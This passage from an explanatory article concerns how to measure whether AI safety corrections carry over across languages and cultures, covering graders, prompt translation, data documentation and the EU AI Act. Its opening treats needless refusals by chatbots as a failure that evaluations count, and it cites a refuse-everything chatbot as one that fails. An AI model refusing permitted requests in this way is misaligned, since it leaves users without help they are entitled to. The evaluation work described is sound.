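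The total gives needless refusals and harmful replies equal weight, and it depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. It is safer to set separate limits in advance, such as at most 10% harmful replies and at most 10% needless refusals in every group. Both the chatbot that refuses everything and the one that works only for A would then fail.

Safety training can also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cohere's researchers trained the multilingual model Aya 101 to refuse harmful requests, using examples translated into 101 languages. Human experts found 78% to 89% fewer harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them, but the general quality of the model's output declined. A complete test would therefore also count irrelevant replies and compare how helpful the remaining answers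 are, as the Safety Cost does.

### Prompts and graders

Translated prompts keep the subject constant, which makes results in two languages easier to compare. But translation can distort a prompt, and it carries over the original's cultural assumptions. Peppin and colleagues report that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used English test of knowledge and reasoning, require specific knowledge of Western culture. Of its geography questions, 85% focus on North America or Europe.

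Locally written prompts can include threats and taboos that translated prompts miss, but one country's writers may produce harder prompts than another's. Differences between countries in the rate of harmful responses after correction could then reflect the difficulty of the prompts as well as the quality of the correction. Measuring how much the rate falls on each country's own prompts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because responses to some prompts are harder to correct than others. The developer can calculate one carry-over ratio from translated prompts and another from local ones. A high ratio for translated prompts and a low one for local prompts would suggest that the correction handles familiar harms in the new language but misses local ones.

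The choice of grader can distort the results just as much. Suppose a grader model detects 90% of harmful replies in A's language but only 60% in D's, and never flags a harmless one. If D's true rate fell from 40% to 26%, the measured rate would fall from 24% to 15.6%, while A's measured rate would fall from 36% to 4.5%. The measured carry-over ratio would then be 27% instead of 40%, while D's remaining rate of harmful replies would look much lower than it is.

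Agreement between a model and human graders is reassuring only for languages the humans can read. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's grades with two human evaluators' grades on 300 replies in ten languages. Native speakers assessed the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages. The high agreement reported is therefore weaker evidence for Swahili or Javanese, where translation might hide the same insult from both the people and the model. Zhang and colleagues also checked agreement among three different grading models, but this can't rule out errors that all three share.

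Human grades can be misleading when the graders come from a different population than the users. To check for this, the developer could have people from A and D grade the same replies to D's prompts, translated where needed. If A's graders called 10% of the corrected replies harmful and D's called 26% harmful, the correction would have succeeded by A's standards and largely failed by D's. Poor translation could also produce such a gap, so bilingual graders should check some of the translations.

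Since human grading is expensive, a model can grade everything while people from each group grade a random sample. The developer can use the human grades to estimate the grading model's error rate in each group and adjust the results. A single error rate for all groups would hide the difference between 90% and 60%.

### Datasheets and data statements

Others can repeat these calculations only if the developer publishes the necessary counts. Two documentation formats cover some of them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed one, the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer questions about why and how they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. The questions include whether a sample is representative of the larger set and how the makers checked this.

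Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data in 2018. A data statement describes the language variety, the speakers or writers, the annotators and the situation in which people produced the text. Describing writers and annotators separately is useful for behaviour corrections, because a dataset may contain prompts from many countries but judgements from only one.

A developer can complete either format without providing useful information. For example, they could answer a question about demographics with "Our raters came from diverse backgrounds", but nobody could use that answer to calculate a distance. For the invented pool, a useful record would give the four target shares, the number of raters in each group (700, 150, 100 and 50), and the number of ratings from each group. It would also include the raters' instructions, the aggregation rule and every rater's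 group, stored under an anonymous identifier. Even anonymous records can reveal who someone is in a small group, so the developer may have to restrict access to the records.

Hadfield and Konya describe their index as a numerical counterpart to the mainly verbal descriptions in datasheets and in model cards, the equivalent documents for finished models. Sahu and colleagues point out that such documents usually omit which cultures and places the data concern. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a study that found model cards for only 44% of the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

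### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires representative data, but only for high-risk systems. This legal category includes AI for screening job applicants, but not every general chatbot. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and testing data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and take account of the system's geographical and behavioural setting. Providers must also check the data for harmful biases and gaps.

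The law sets no maximum distance or minimum number of raters. Providers can meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so a developer whose raters mostly come from A could add a second pool with many raters from D. Under Recital 67, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the labels should be representative too. This suggests that providers should consider who judged the examples as well as where the text came from.

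The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The same amendment made it easier to check other systems for bias. Measuring balance by ethnicity or religion requires sensitive personal data, which European law normally restricts. *Article 4a*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, now allows developers of other AI systems and models to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain serious biases. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require them to carry out such checks.

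Developers of general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots, must instead publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover every stage from pretraining to alignment and may help other companies assess how diverse the data are. But for the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, developers need only report which of three very broad ranges it falls in. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so the required figures aren't enough to calculate a distance like the 0.45 in the example.

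Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators. Under the relevant annex, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must cover the data's main characteristics and, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases. Outside researchers can mainly examine the public summaries, and few existed at first. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish summaries had applied to new models since August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty took effect.

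Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 criteria for judging these summaries, covering qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility. The criteria assess how well a company describes its data, so a clear and complete account of a badly unbalanced dataset could still score highly.
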